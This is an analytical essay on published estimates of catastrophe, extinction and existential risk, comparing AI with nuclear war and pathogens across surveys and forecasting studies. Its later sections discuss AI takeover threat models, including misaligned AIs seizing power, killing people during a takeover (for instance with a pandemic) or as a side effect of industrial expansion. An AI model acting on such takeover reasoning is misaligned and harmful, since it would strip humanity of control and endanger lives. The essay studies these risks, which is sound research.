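Researchers have set the threshold for a catastrophe at different levels. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts and called an outcome catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked about a million deaths, a billion deaths and extinction. In a book they edited, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković counted events that cause roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Baum notes in a 2009 review of the book.

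| Threshold | Share of today's population | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 0.012% | Saeri and colleagues |
| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage | 0.12% | Bostrom and Ćirković |
| More than 10% of people dead within five years | 10% (about 830 million) | XPT |
| 1 billion deaths | 12% | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Population falls by more than 95% | 95% | Metaculus, a forecasting website |
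| Population falls below 5,000 | 99.99994% | XPT |
| No survivors | 100% | Hubinger, Gowers |

The 10% threshold is now a little below a billion deaths, and it will pass a billion if the world population goes above ten billion.

A disaster can meet the lowest threshold on cost while killing far fewer people than the threshold requires. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people. The damage and death criteria in Bostrom and Ćirković's definition are closer to equivalent, at $1 million of damage per death, ten times the ratio in Saeri and colleagues' definition.

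Labels can also mislead when the number of deaths required is very high. Hadshar lists a 1.9% forecast from Metaculus among estimates of extinction from AI, but the forecast was for a fall in population of more than 95%, which could leave up to 415 million people alive.

### The extinction share

The extinction share is the fraction of catastrophes above a given threshold that end in extinction. If every extinction also passes the lower threshold, then

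extinction share = P(extinction) / P(catastrophe)

The superforecasters' medians for 2100 give these shares for catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity:

| Danger | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural dangers other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
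| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

On these figures, more than one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes and one in 80 caused by engineered pathogens.

A ratio of medians only approximates a conditional probability, and it may not match what any forecaster believes. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.2%. The medians are 2% and 0.2%, which implies that 10% of catastrophes would end in extinction. But that share is 50% in the first person's answers and 1% in the other two's. In the real data, Grilo found that ten of 161 participants gave nuclear extinction a probability of exactly zero, so their share is also zero. As with the yearly rates, it would be better to calculate the share from each person's own answers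 first.

Not every extinction would also count as a catastrophe. If AI caused the population to decline slowly over several generations, humanity could go extinct without AI ever killing 10% of people within five years. And if a war began in 2095 and its last survivors died in 2110, it would count only as a catastrophe in estimates of risk by 2100.

The pathogen shares deserve the least weight. According to Williams, who helped write up the tournament's results on biological risks, the organizers feared that open discussion would spread dangerous ideas. They therefore put the pathogen questions in separate surveys, where participants gave numbers without written reasons. Only seven biosecurity experts answered the final survey. They gave a 1.01% chance of extinction from pathogens of any kind by 2100, 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%.

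### Where the ranking reverses

To get from the chance of catastrophe to the chance of extinction, we multiply by the extinction share. For AI and nuclear weapons, the ratio of the two extinction risks is therefore

0.38 / 0.074 = (2.13 / 4) × (17.8 / 1.85) ≈ 5.1

An AI catastrophe is about half as likely as a nuclear one, but the share of AI catastrophes that cause extinction is nearly ten times as large. The two extinction risks would be equal if the AI share were just under twice the nuclear share, so AI would still rank higher for extinction even if there were a fairly large error in the shares.

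The rankings of other dangers also change. Superforecasters thought natural pathogens were slightly more likely than engineered ones to kill a tenth of humanity, but less than a fifth as likely to cause extinction. They also thought natural pathogens were 20 times as likely as asteroids, supervolcanoes and similar dangers to cause a catastrophe, but less than half as likely to cause extinction.

The reversal between AI and nuclear weapons depends on the date. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and ten times as likely to cause extinction. For the period to 2050, they thought nuclear weapons were two and a half times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

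The experts' forecasts rank AI above nuclear weapons at both thresholds. AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction, while nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 8% and 0.55%. The estimate for AI is thus one and a half times as high for catastrophe and more than five times as high for extinction. This comparison is weaker than the superforecasters' because different people judged each danger, and specialists may worry more about their own subject.

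Extinction also makes up a smaller share of AI catastrophe risk among the superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers. They gave AI a 1.82% chance of causing a catastrophe, close to the full group's figure, but only a 0.088% chance of causing extinction, or just under 5% of the catastrophe figure. Superforecasters as a whole gave nuclear weapons a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, so AI's lead would be small if the best predictors gave nuclear weapons the same chance.

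Which ranking matters depends on what someone wants to prevent. Hadshar reports that when participants had an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers to allocate to reducing these risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Participants also divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk, with AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at present, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more in total.

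Counting expected deaths gives a ranking between the two. If extinction kills all 8.3 billion people alive today and every lesser catastrophe kills only the minimum of 10%, the superforecasters' medians imply 46 million expected deaths from AI and 39 million from nuclear weapons by 2100. If the lesser catastrophes instead kill more than about 1.2 billion people on average, nuclear weapons cause more expected deaths than AI. A reader who cares equally about every person alive today therefore needs to know how many people a survivable nuclear war would kill, and neither of the tournament's thresholds measures that.

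### The 2008 survey

Sandberg and Bostrom's survey provides a partial check because it covered three levels of harm. They circulated it at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008 and asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The last column below shows the median for extinction divided by the median for a billion deaths.

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction share |
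|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

The respondents thought nuclear war was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but only a fifth as likely to kill everyone. The tournament's superforecasters gave much lower probabilities 14 years later, but in almost the same pattern. The reversal was larger for natural pandemics, which the respondents thought were six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, equally likely to kill a billion, and only a hundredth as likely to kill everyone.

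The 100% share for AI probably comes partly from the wording. The question covered only superintelligent AI, which excludes smaller disasters caused by less capable systems, so respondents may have pictured a single all-or-nothing event. The share may also be 100% because different people supplied the two medians, as in the earlier example of three forecasters.

Sandberg and Bostrom also counted deaths differently across risks. For AI and war, they asked about the total killed before 2100, but for pandemics they asked about the single deadliest one. Several small nuclear wars could therefore reach a million deaths together, but deaths from separate pandemics were not added up. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Their informal survey can support the tournament's finding but adds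 little confidence in the exact size of any share.

### What history suggests about severity

The historical record gives a rough idea of how much rarer large disasters are than small ones. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (Steinhardt, 2022) found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Events that killed 10% were about a tenth as frequent, at 0.2% a year.

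Steinhardt compiled the events from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Among events that killed more than 1% of humanity, he found that a disaster ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common. Below 1% the relationship is weaker. Events that killed at least 0.1% happened at a rate of 8% a year, only four times the rate for events that killed at least 1%, possibly because the records miss many smaller disasters. Old records are patchy, and disasters have been less common since about 1960, so these rates may not describe the present well.

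Extending the pattern from 10% of humanity to 100% gives a yearly extinction risk of 0.02% and an extinction share of 10%. That yearly risk is nearly three times the near-certain upper limit on natural extinction risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival. For the kinds of disaster our ancestors faced, frequency must therefore fall much faster than in this pattern as the death toll approaches 100%.

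*Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an analysis of past epidemics, makes the speed of the fall explicit. It fits the deadliest years on record to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that deaths exceed a fraction x of the population is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest death toll included, as a fraction of the population, and α determines how quickly larger tolls become rarer. The extinction share for catastrophes that kill over 10% is 0.1^α. An α of 1 gives Steinhardt's pattern and a share of 10%, and an α of 2 gives 1%. The superforecasters' shares correspond to an α of about 0.75 for AI, 1.7 for nuclear weapons and 1.9 for engineered pathogens. They therefore expected a large AI disaster to be much more likely to cause extinction than a large disaster from either of the other two.

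The method gives very different answers for war and pandemics. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a related analysis of war deaths, uses data from 1400 to 2000 and follows earlier calculations that put the yearly chance of war causing extinction astronomically low. For pandemics, the method's answer is "possibly". But the war record doesn't include a large nuclear war, and the pandemic record doesn't include an engineered pandemic, so the slope for those dangers has to come from an argument about how they would kill people.

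### Why some disasters leave more survivors

To cause extinction, a catastrophe has to reach people who live far from everyone else and keep killing after most of the population is dead. Arguments over what share of catastrophes would cause extinction are mostly about these two requirements.

A nuclear war would kill far more people in some regions than in others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, forecasters point out that a war between great powers would hit the Northern Hemisphere harder than the Southern, and that the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands are unlikely targets. Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, adds that fallout can travel hundreds of kilometres but would stop being lethal before it reached more distant places. War plans also favour exploding weapons in the air over cities, which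 destroys more buildings but leaves little lethal fallout on the ground.

Nuclear war could threaten distant survivors mainly through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. Climate modellers disagree about how severe it would be. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, while another expects less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere. Even under the first team's estimate, around three billion people could survive.

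Nuclear experts gave twice the superforecasters' probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, but more than seven times their probability of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some forecasters distrusted the research on nuclear winter because many of the researchers had campaigned for arms control, though one team noted that frightening results might have led them to campaign.

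A disaster that killed most people might still not lead to extinction. The essay *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* guesses that more than 99.9% of humanity would have to die, leaving fewer than about eight million people, before extinction became more likely than not. The guess could be wrong if the survivors faced more natural disasters than expected, or if small groups avoided one another for fear of infection and became too small to sustain themselves.

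A natural pathogen that kills most of its hosts runs out of people to infect, which limits the deaths it can cause. Steinhardt notes exceptions, including pathogens that stay infectious for a long time and those that also live in another species. One tournament team also observed that humanity could survive even an extreme bioweapon if a single uncontacted tribe stayed completely isolated. Someone designing a pathogen could try to overcome these limits, which may be why superforecasters gave engineered pathogens about seven times the extinction share of natural ones.

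AI might continue to kill people after a war or epidemic would have ended. Steinhardt's discussion of animal extinctions suggests why. Most predators decline when their prey becomes scarce, which gives the prey a chance to recover. Human hunters could drive large mammals to extinction partly because they had plenty of other food. Similarly, an AI that could maintain its own power stations and factories would not need people to survive. An AI that still depended on human workers would be more like an ordinary predator, since killing them would threaten its own survival.

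Not needing people doesn't give an AI a reason to hunt down the last of them. Several tournament teams argued that remote communities would be no threat and wouldn't be worth the effort of finding. One team compared them to raccoons, which nobody would expect an AI to exterminate. Another noted that two million people live in the Sahara, far more than the 5,000 survivors needed to avoid extinction as the tournament defined it.

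Other forecasters replied that an AI might kill everyone without looking for them. It could lower the amount of oxygen in the air to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers. It might also invent weapons that nobody has imagined. Living on a remote island would then offer little protection. These examples are speculative, but they explain how someone could think a large AI disaster is much more likely than a nuclear war to kill everyone.

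The AI category also includes different kinds of events. An AI system might help terrorists make a pathogen or lead a government into a nuclear war, and those disasters would probably leave about as many survivors as similar ones without AI. If half of AI catastrophes were of that kind and had an extinction share of 1%, the other half would need a share of 35% to produce the overall 18%. The overall share therefore depends on which AI disasters a forecaster considers likely and how deadly each would be.

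### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used a much lower threshold in their Delphi study, a type of survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and reasoning, and can revise their own. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025 and covered 24 AI risks, including cyberattacks, false information, unemployment and the concentration of power. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

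The experts estimated each risk's chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and companies continue their present practices but add no new safeguards specific to AI. The experts' average estimate in this scenario was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, it was above 10% for only five risks, but still at least 5% for all 24.

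| Risk | Business as usual | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

None of these is an extinction risk. Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the catastrophic level included hard-to-measure damage to civilization, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts rating the same risk could therefore have pictured an expensive cyberattack, a pandemic or a lasting dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equally bad, and suggest that a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They originally planned a threshold of $10 billion but raised it after pilot tests because some of the risks already cost more than that each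 year.

The 18 figures also can't be combined into a total, because the risks overlap and are probably correlated. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

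IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the study correctly and then mentions the tournament's estimate of a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. That 3% is the AI experts' median for an outcome that kills about 8,000 times as many people as the Delphi study's threshold. A hurried reader who compares it directly with the Delphi study's figure of over 10% in five years could wrongly conclude that experts have become far more pessimistic.

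The tournament's forecasts for 2030 are a closer comparison, though they still require the death of 10% of humanity. AI experts gave that outcome a 0.35% chance, about a sixtieth of the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Steinhardt's historical rates suggest that the difference in death thresholds alone could explain much of this gap. Events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity were 40 times as common as those that killed 10%, and a million deaths is only 0.012% of humanity. The Delphi study's financial threshold should widen the gap further. Thresholds less easily explain the superforecasters' 0.01%, since the Delphi figure is more than 2,000 times as high. The groups probably disagreed about AI itself, and the Delphi experts also answered three years later, when AI was much more capable.

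The superforecasters' 18% share applies only to disasters that kill more than 800 million people, so using it to turn the Delphi result into an extinction estimate would be a mistake. The share would be far smaller for disasters that kill a million people or only cost $100 billion, and the Delphi study did not collect estimates of it. Multiplying the Delphi study's 21.5% by 18% gives almost a 4% chance of extinction by 2030, about 190 times the estimate from the tournament's AI experts.

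## Outcomes in which people survive but the future is lost

An existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill anyone. If AI systems permanently took control of the world, or one dictatorship ruled it forever, billions of people might still live out their lives, and a definition based on a death threshold would exclude the outcome. A nuclear war or pandemic would have to destroy civilization permanently to cause this kind of loss, while AI could end human control and leave civilization running.

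### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he specified that this meant potential for "desirable future development" and listed four ways to lose it. Humanity could die out early. It could collapse or stop advancing, and so fall short of technological maturity, his term for roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. It could reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form. Or it could reach maturity in a good form and then ruin its prospects.

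Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe refers to intelligent life from Earth, which need not be human. If our descendants gradually changed themselves until no *Homo sapiens* remained, the species would be extinct, but the potential of intelligent life from Earth might be intact. Human extinction is therefore not always an existential catastrophe, even though the term also covers outcomes in which people survive.

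Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It can take three forms: extinction; unrecoverable collapse, in which survivors lose civilization everywhere and never regain it; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization continues in a terrible form that nobody can escape. A small group might impose such a dystopia on everyone else, or people might drift into one that nobody wants or choose one because of a mistaken ideology. Disempowerment by AI fits best in the dystopia category, although disempowered people might live comfortably.

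*The Precipice* gives these estimates for the next hundred years, which already allow for humanity's likely response to each danger:

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
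| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that doesn't do what people intend | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord considers his estimates rough orders of magnitude and says the true risk could easily be three times higher or lower. He doesn't divide any of them among the three forms of existential catastrophe. His one in ten for AI could be nearly all extinction or mostly disempowerment, so it implies only that he puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or less. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field, Cremer and Kemp (2021) note that the media have repeatedly reported his one in six as the chance of extinction.

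### Whether survivors would rebuild

For nuclear war and pandemics, the wider definition mainly adds unrecoverable collapse. Ord thinks this would be hard to bring about because it would have to reach every region, since one surviving civilization could eventually resettle the others. Even in a nuclear winter, he finds it hard to see why New Zealand or south-eastern Australia would lose most of their technology. European civilization survived the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people.

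If civilization disappeared everywhere, Ord thinks survivors would probably rebuild it. Isolated peoples have founded civilizations at least seven times. Survivors would also have domesticated crops and animals, which the earliest farmers had to breed from wild species, and could take metal from ruined cities instead of smelting ore. Books and tools would be scattered across the world. Ord also argues that abandoned mines would give survivors better access to coal than anyone had in the eighteenth century, despite the common worry that modern industry has used up the most accessible coal.

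Luisa Rodriguez, whose essay on the collapse of civilization is the source of the 99.9% guess, examined only whether collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction. She did not estimate the chance that survivors would remain at a low level of technology indefinitely, and she calls her work a first step. Anyone who uses her conclusion about extinction therefore needs a separate estimate of the chance of recovery.

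The introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* explains why recovery matters so much. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be far worse than the death of 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. On that view, a disaster that kills 99% of people is far less bad than extinction if the remaining 1% can rebuild.

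Survivors would have a very long time to try. Suppose that in each year they have a constant chance g of rebuilding civilization and a constant chance e of dying out. The chance that they rebuild before they die out is

g / (g + e)

If survivors' annual chance of rebuilding, g, is 1 in 10,000, the average wait is 10,000 years, roughly the time between the first farms and the first factories. If their annual chance of extinction, e, is 1 in 100,000, they would rebuild in 91% of cases. This calculation assumes that rebuilding is possible. If there is a 20% chance that it isn't, perhaps because survivors lack some essential resource, the overall chance of rebuilding falls to 73%. Extra time can't reduce the risk of permanent collapse below the chance that rebuilding is impossible.

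Even a small chance of permanent collapse can greatly increase the existential risk from war or disease. The table below starts with the tournament superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk by 2100. It then adds the risk of permanent collapse, under different assumptions about how likely survivors are to never rebuild after a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

| Chance that survivors never rebuild | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens |
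|---|---|---|
| 0 (extinction only) | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.018% |
| 5% | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.47% | 0.089% |

If these catastrophes have an average 10% chance of ending in permanent collapse, the nuclear risk is more than six times the risk of extinction alone. Ten percent seems too pessimistic, because many of these catastrophes would leave over seven billion people alive, most of them in working countries. The worst ones would have to end in permanent collapse very often to bring the average up to 10%. If Ord is right about rebuilding, a figure of 1% or less is easier to defend, and the risk of extinction alone then gives at least the right order of magnitude for the nuclear risk.

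### AI takeover with most people alive

In 2023 Paul Christiano published separate estimates for several outcomes of AI development, because people kept confusing them. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping humans. He thought people might survive a takeover and that the resulting future might not be objectively terrible, though he expected it to be pretty bad on average.

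| Outcome | Estimate | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by AI that other AI builds later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

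Of the 46 percentage points, 26 come from futures in which most people are still alive, with 11 from takeovers and 15 from the other failures. A journalist could report either 20% or 46% from the same post as Christiano's p(doom). Neither is his estimate of extinction, because "most humans" meant more than half.

Christiano's ten-year period begins when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so his figures are not probabilities that something happens by a given calendar date. He also warned that each number has about half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but his view that a ruined future was more likely than mass death doesn't depend on them.

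One commenter, who put the chance of an AI takeover at 24%, expected many people to live reasonable lives in about half of those cases. The commenter thought the world seemed robust, and so worried less than Christiano about failures without a takeover. The two broadly agreed about the risk of AI taking control, but disagreed more about what else could permanently ruin the future.

### How many people a takeover would kill

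In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people die if misaligned AIs take over. He guesses that 50% of people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Extinction contributes 25 percentage points of that average. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which contributes roughly another 25.

Greenblatt counts AIs seizing effectively all power as a takeover, but not AIs gaining it through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour. He counts people as dead if they are altered without their consent until they are, in effect, someone else. He defines extinction as a takeover leaving no humans alive within 300 years. He doesn't count cases in which people knowingly choose to die out or to become something very different.

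The largest danger in Greenblatt's account comes from industrial growth. AIs that cared nothing about people might boil the oceans or dismantle the Earth for materials, killing everyone as a side effect. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI that cared even slightly about people might accept that. It might also spare them in the hope of a reward from aliens who care about human survival.

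He estimates about a 70% chance that such a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for the possibility that some AIs care much more than that and others don't want rapid growth at all, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth causes extinction. AIs that actively want to kill people, or do something to them equivalent to killing, add about four percentage points. Killing during the takeover itself adds about five, since AIs might, for example, use a pandemic to help them win or to prevent later resistance.

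A commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little about people. The commenter argued that developers skilled enough to make AI care in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover. Another critic expected about 89% of people to die in a takeover. The commenter's argument is strongest against the idea that AIs would learn to care about people in training, and it doesn't rule out AIs keeping people alive in the hope of a reward from others. But Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and his answer depends heavily on motives that nobody has yet been able to observe in such an AI.

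Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 20% and accepted Greenblatt's estimates would give a 5% chance of extinction from takeover. They would also expect takeover to kill 10% of humanity on average, including the cases where no takeover happens. If every takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, the same person would put the chance of existential catastrophe from takeover at 20%, four times their extinction estimate.

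### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, the organizers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees beforehand for a single probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

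Several respondents objected that extinction and permanent disempowerment are different outcomes. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans left. A third made an exception for a successor species that humans had deliberately put in charge and that kept many human values. The distinction mattered much less to a respondent who thought ceding control would probably lead to extinction.

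These people gave probabilities for different events, so the 25% is a median of answers to several questions. The AI Impacts survey of researchers also combined extinction and disempowerment in one question.

The word "disempowerment" also leaves unclear whether dictatorships count. When the organizers asked which dangers deserved more resources, 43 of the 59 respondents chose "more" or "much more" for AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Ord would count that state as an unrecoverable dystopia, but a few humans would still be in power, so a respondent could reasonably have excluded it from their estimate. The headline figure of 25% may therefore omit much of the danger to which the group most wanted to devote more resources.

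The question also didn't specify a cause, and one respondent mentioned nuclear war as a possibility, so the 25% isn't strictly an estimate of risk from AI. The organizers had invited people who already took existential risk seriously. A critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

### Sceptics and worried experts

A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute gives better evidence of how much estimates depend on the outcome, because the same people estimated several outcomes. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eight weeks of discussion in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

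The main question was about existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, but its definition covered only extinction and unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted if it began before 2100 and kept the human population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. During the project, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose slightly to 0.12%.

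The researchers first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but after interviews with experts, they could not find a satisfactory test for whether a dystopia was unrecoverable or humanity's potential was gone. Greenblatt later told them that their definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He expected AIs to run a fast-growing economy and keep some humans alive, so neither the output nor the population limit would apply.

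One worried participant lowered an estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that don't immediately cause extinction. The participant put the chance of such a takeover at about 10%. The estimate apparently fell because fewer takeovers met the definition, though the participant still expected humans to lose control in the ones that didn't.

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a longer list of bad outcomes. These are the medians for 2100:

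| Outcome | Worried experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Humans intentionally use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| The population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low wellbeing, mainly because humans misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low wellbeing, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |

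Both wellbeing outcomes required the population to stay above half its 2023 level. Very low wellbeing meant that the median country scored below 4 out of 10 on a measure of how people rate their lives. Bolivia, the median country for 2020–2022, scored about 5.7.

The sceptics thought both of these outcomes more likely than the worried experts did. Low wellbeing makes up about six-sevenths of the sceptics' combined total, while extinction makes up most of the worried group's. A survey that asked only about extinction would therefore miss nearly everything the sceptics feared from AI this century.

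The institute then asked for the chance that at least one of the six outcomes happens, first by 2100 and then over the next thousand years.

| | Worried experts | Sceptics | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 points |
| Any of the six outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 points |
| Any of the six outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

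Widening the outcomes cut the ratio between the groups' estimates from 167 to 4.6, and lengthening the period then cut it to 1.3. In percentage points, widening the outcomes increased the gap, and only lengthening the period reduced it. Someone who thinks the groups differ mainly over how bad AI could be will prefer the ratio, but someone deciding how much harm to expect this century has more reason to look at the 27-point gap that remains over that period.

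The two groups roughly agree over a thousand years but have opposite views about timing. The worried experts gave 35% for the period before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the years from 2200 to 3023. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. Adding each group's three medians gives 39% for the worried experts and 39.6% for the sceptics. The sceptics' sum is higher than their direct answer of 30%, perhaps because medians don't necessarily add up or because a bad outcome could happen in more than one period. With 11 people in each group, the difference between 30% and 40% is too small to interpret.

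The six outcomes still don't match Ord's definition. A war that halved the population would count even if the world recovered within a century, while a permanent takeover that left people healthy and content would not. The Forecasting Research Institute separately asked when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". Some participants didn't consider this displacement bad, and the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that its definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good.

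### The dispute over humanity's potential

People with very different values can agree on how many died in a disaster, but they may disagree on whether humanity lost its potential. Cremer and Kemp argue that the standard definitions rest on an unusual view of what the future is for. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same category.

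Ord's definition doesn't mention technology, but Cremer and Kemp think it has the same bias in practice. Ord treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, and he devotes much of his account of humanity's potential to settling other worlds. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's openness about his values, because readers can at least see what they are rejecting.

Cremer and Kemp also object to the order of Ord's plan. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level first, and then spend a long time deciding together what its potential is. They argue that nobody can tell whether the risk is low before deciding what would count as losing that potential. The definitions also don't settle how large or how permanent a loss has to be to count.

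A 2021 survey asked 44 people who work on long-term AI questions how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. One reader wondered whether a future 99.9% as good as the best possible one would count, since even a tiny fraction of an astronomically large future is an enormous loss. The survey's author had meant a large relative loss. Losing a tenth of all the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly qualify, but losing one galaxy would not. By that standard, a future in which trillions of people live happily could still count as an existential catastrophe.

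In reply to their own objection, Cremer and Kemp suggest that people can agree that some outcomes are losses without first agreeing on the best future. Almost nobody would want to live in some futures, such as a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could remove many options that people with different values consider good. Cremer and Kemp accept this argument for extinction, but expect far more disagreement about other outcomes.

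The reply is stronger for unrecoverable collapse than they suggest. Permanent collapse would force people to live simply, which people with technology can already choose to do. Even someone who dislikes industrial society might therefore count it as a loss of options. The reply is much weaker for disempowerment, since the safety leaders disagreed about whether a future run by AIs with human values would be a loss.

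Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the risks of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of different futures. For published estimates, that would mean giving separate figures for extinction and each of the other outcomes. Readers could then leave out whatever they don't consider a catastrophe. For example, a reader who doesn't consider a takeover that most people survive a catastrophe can subtract 11 points from Christiano's 46% and get 35%, but can't adjust Ord's one in ten in a similar way.

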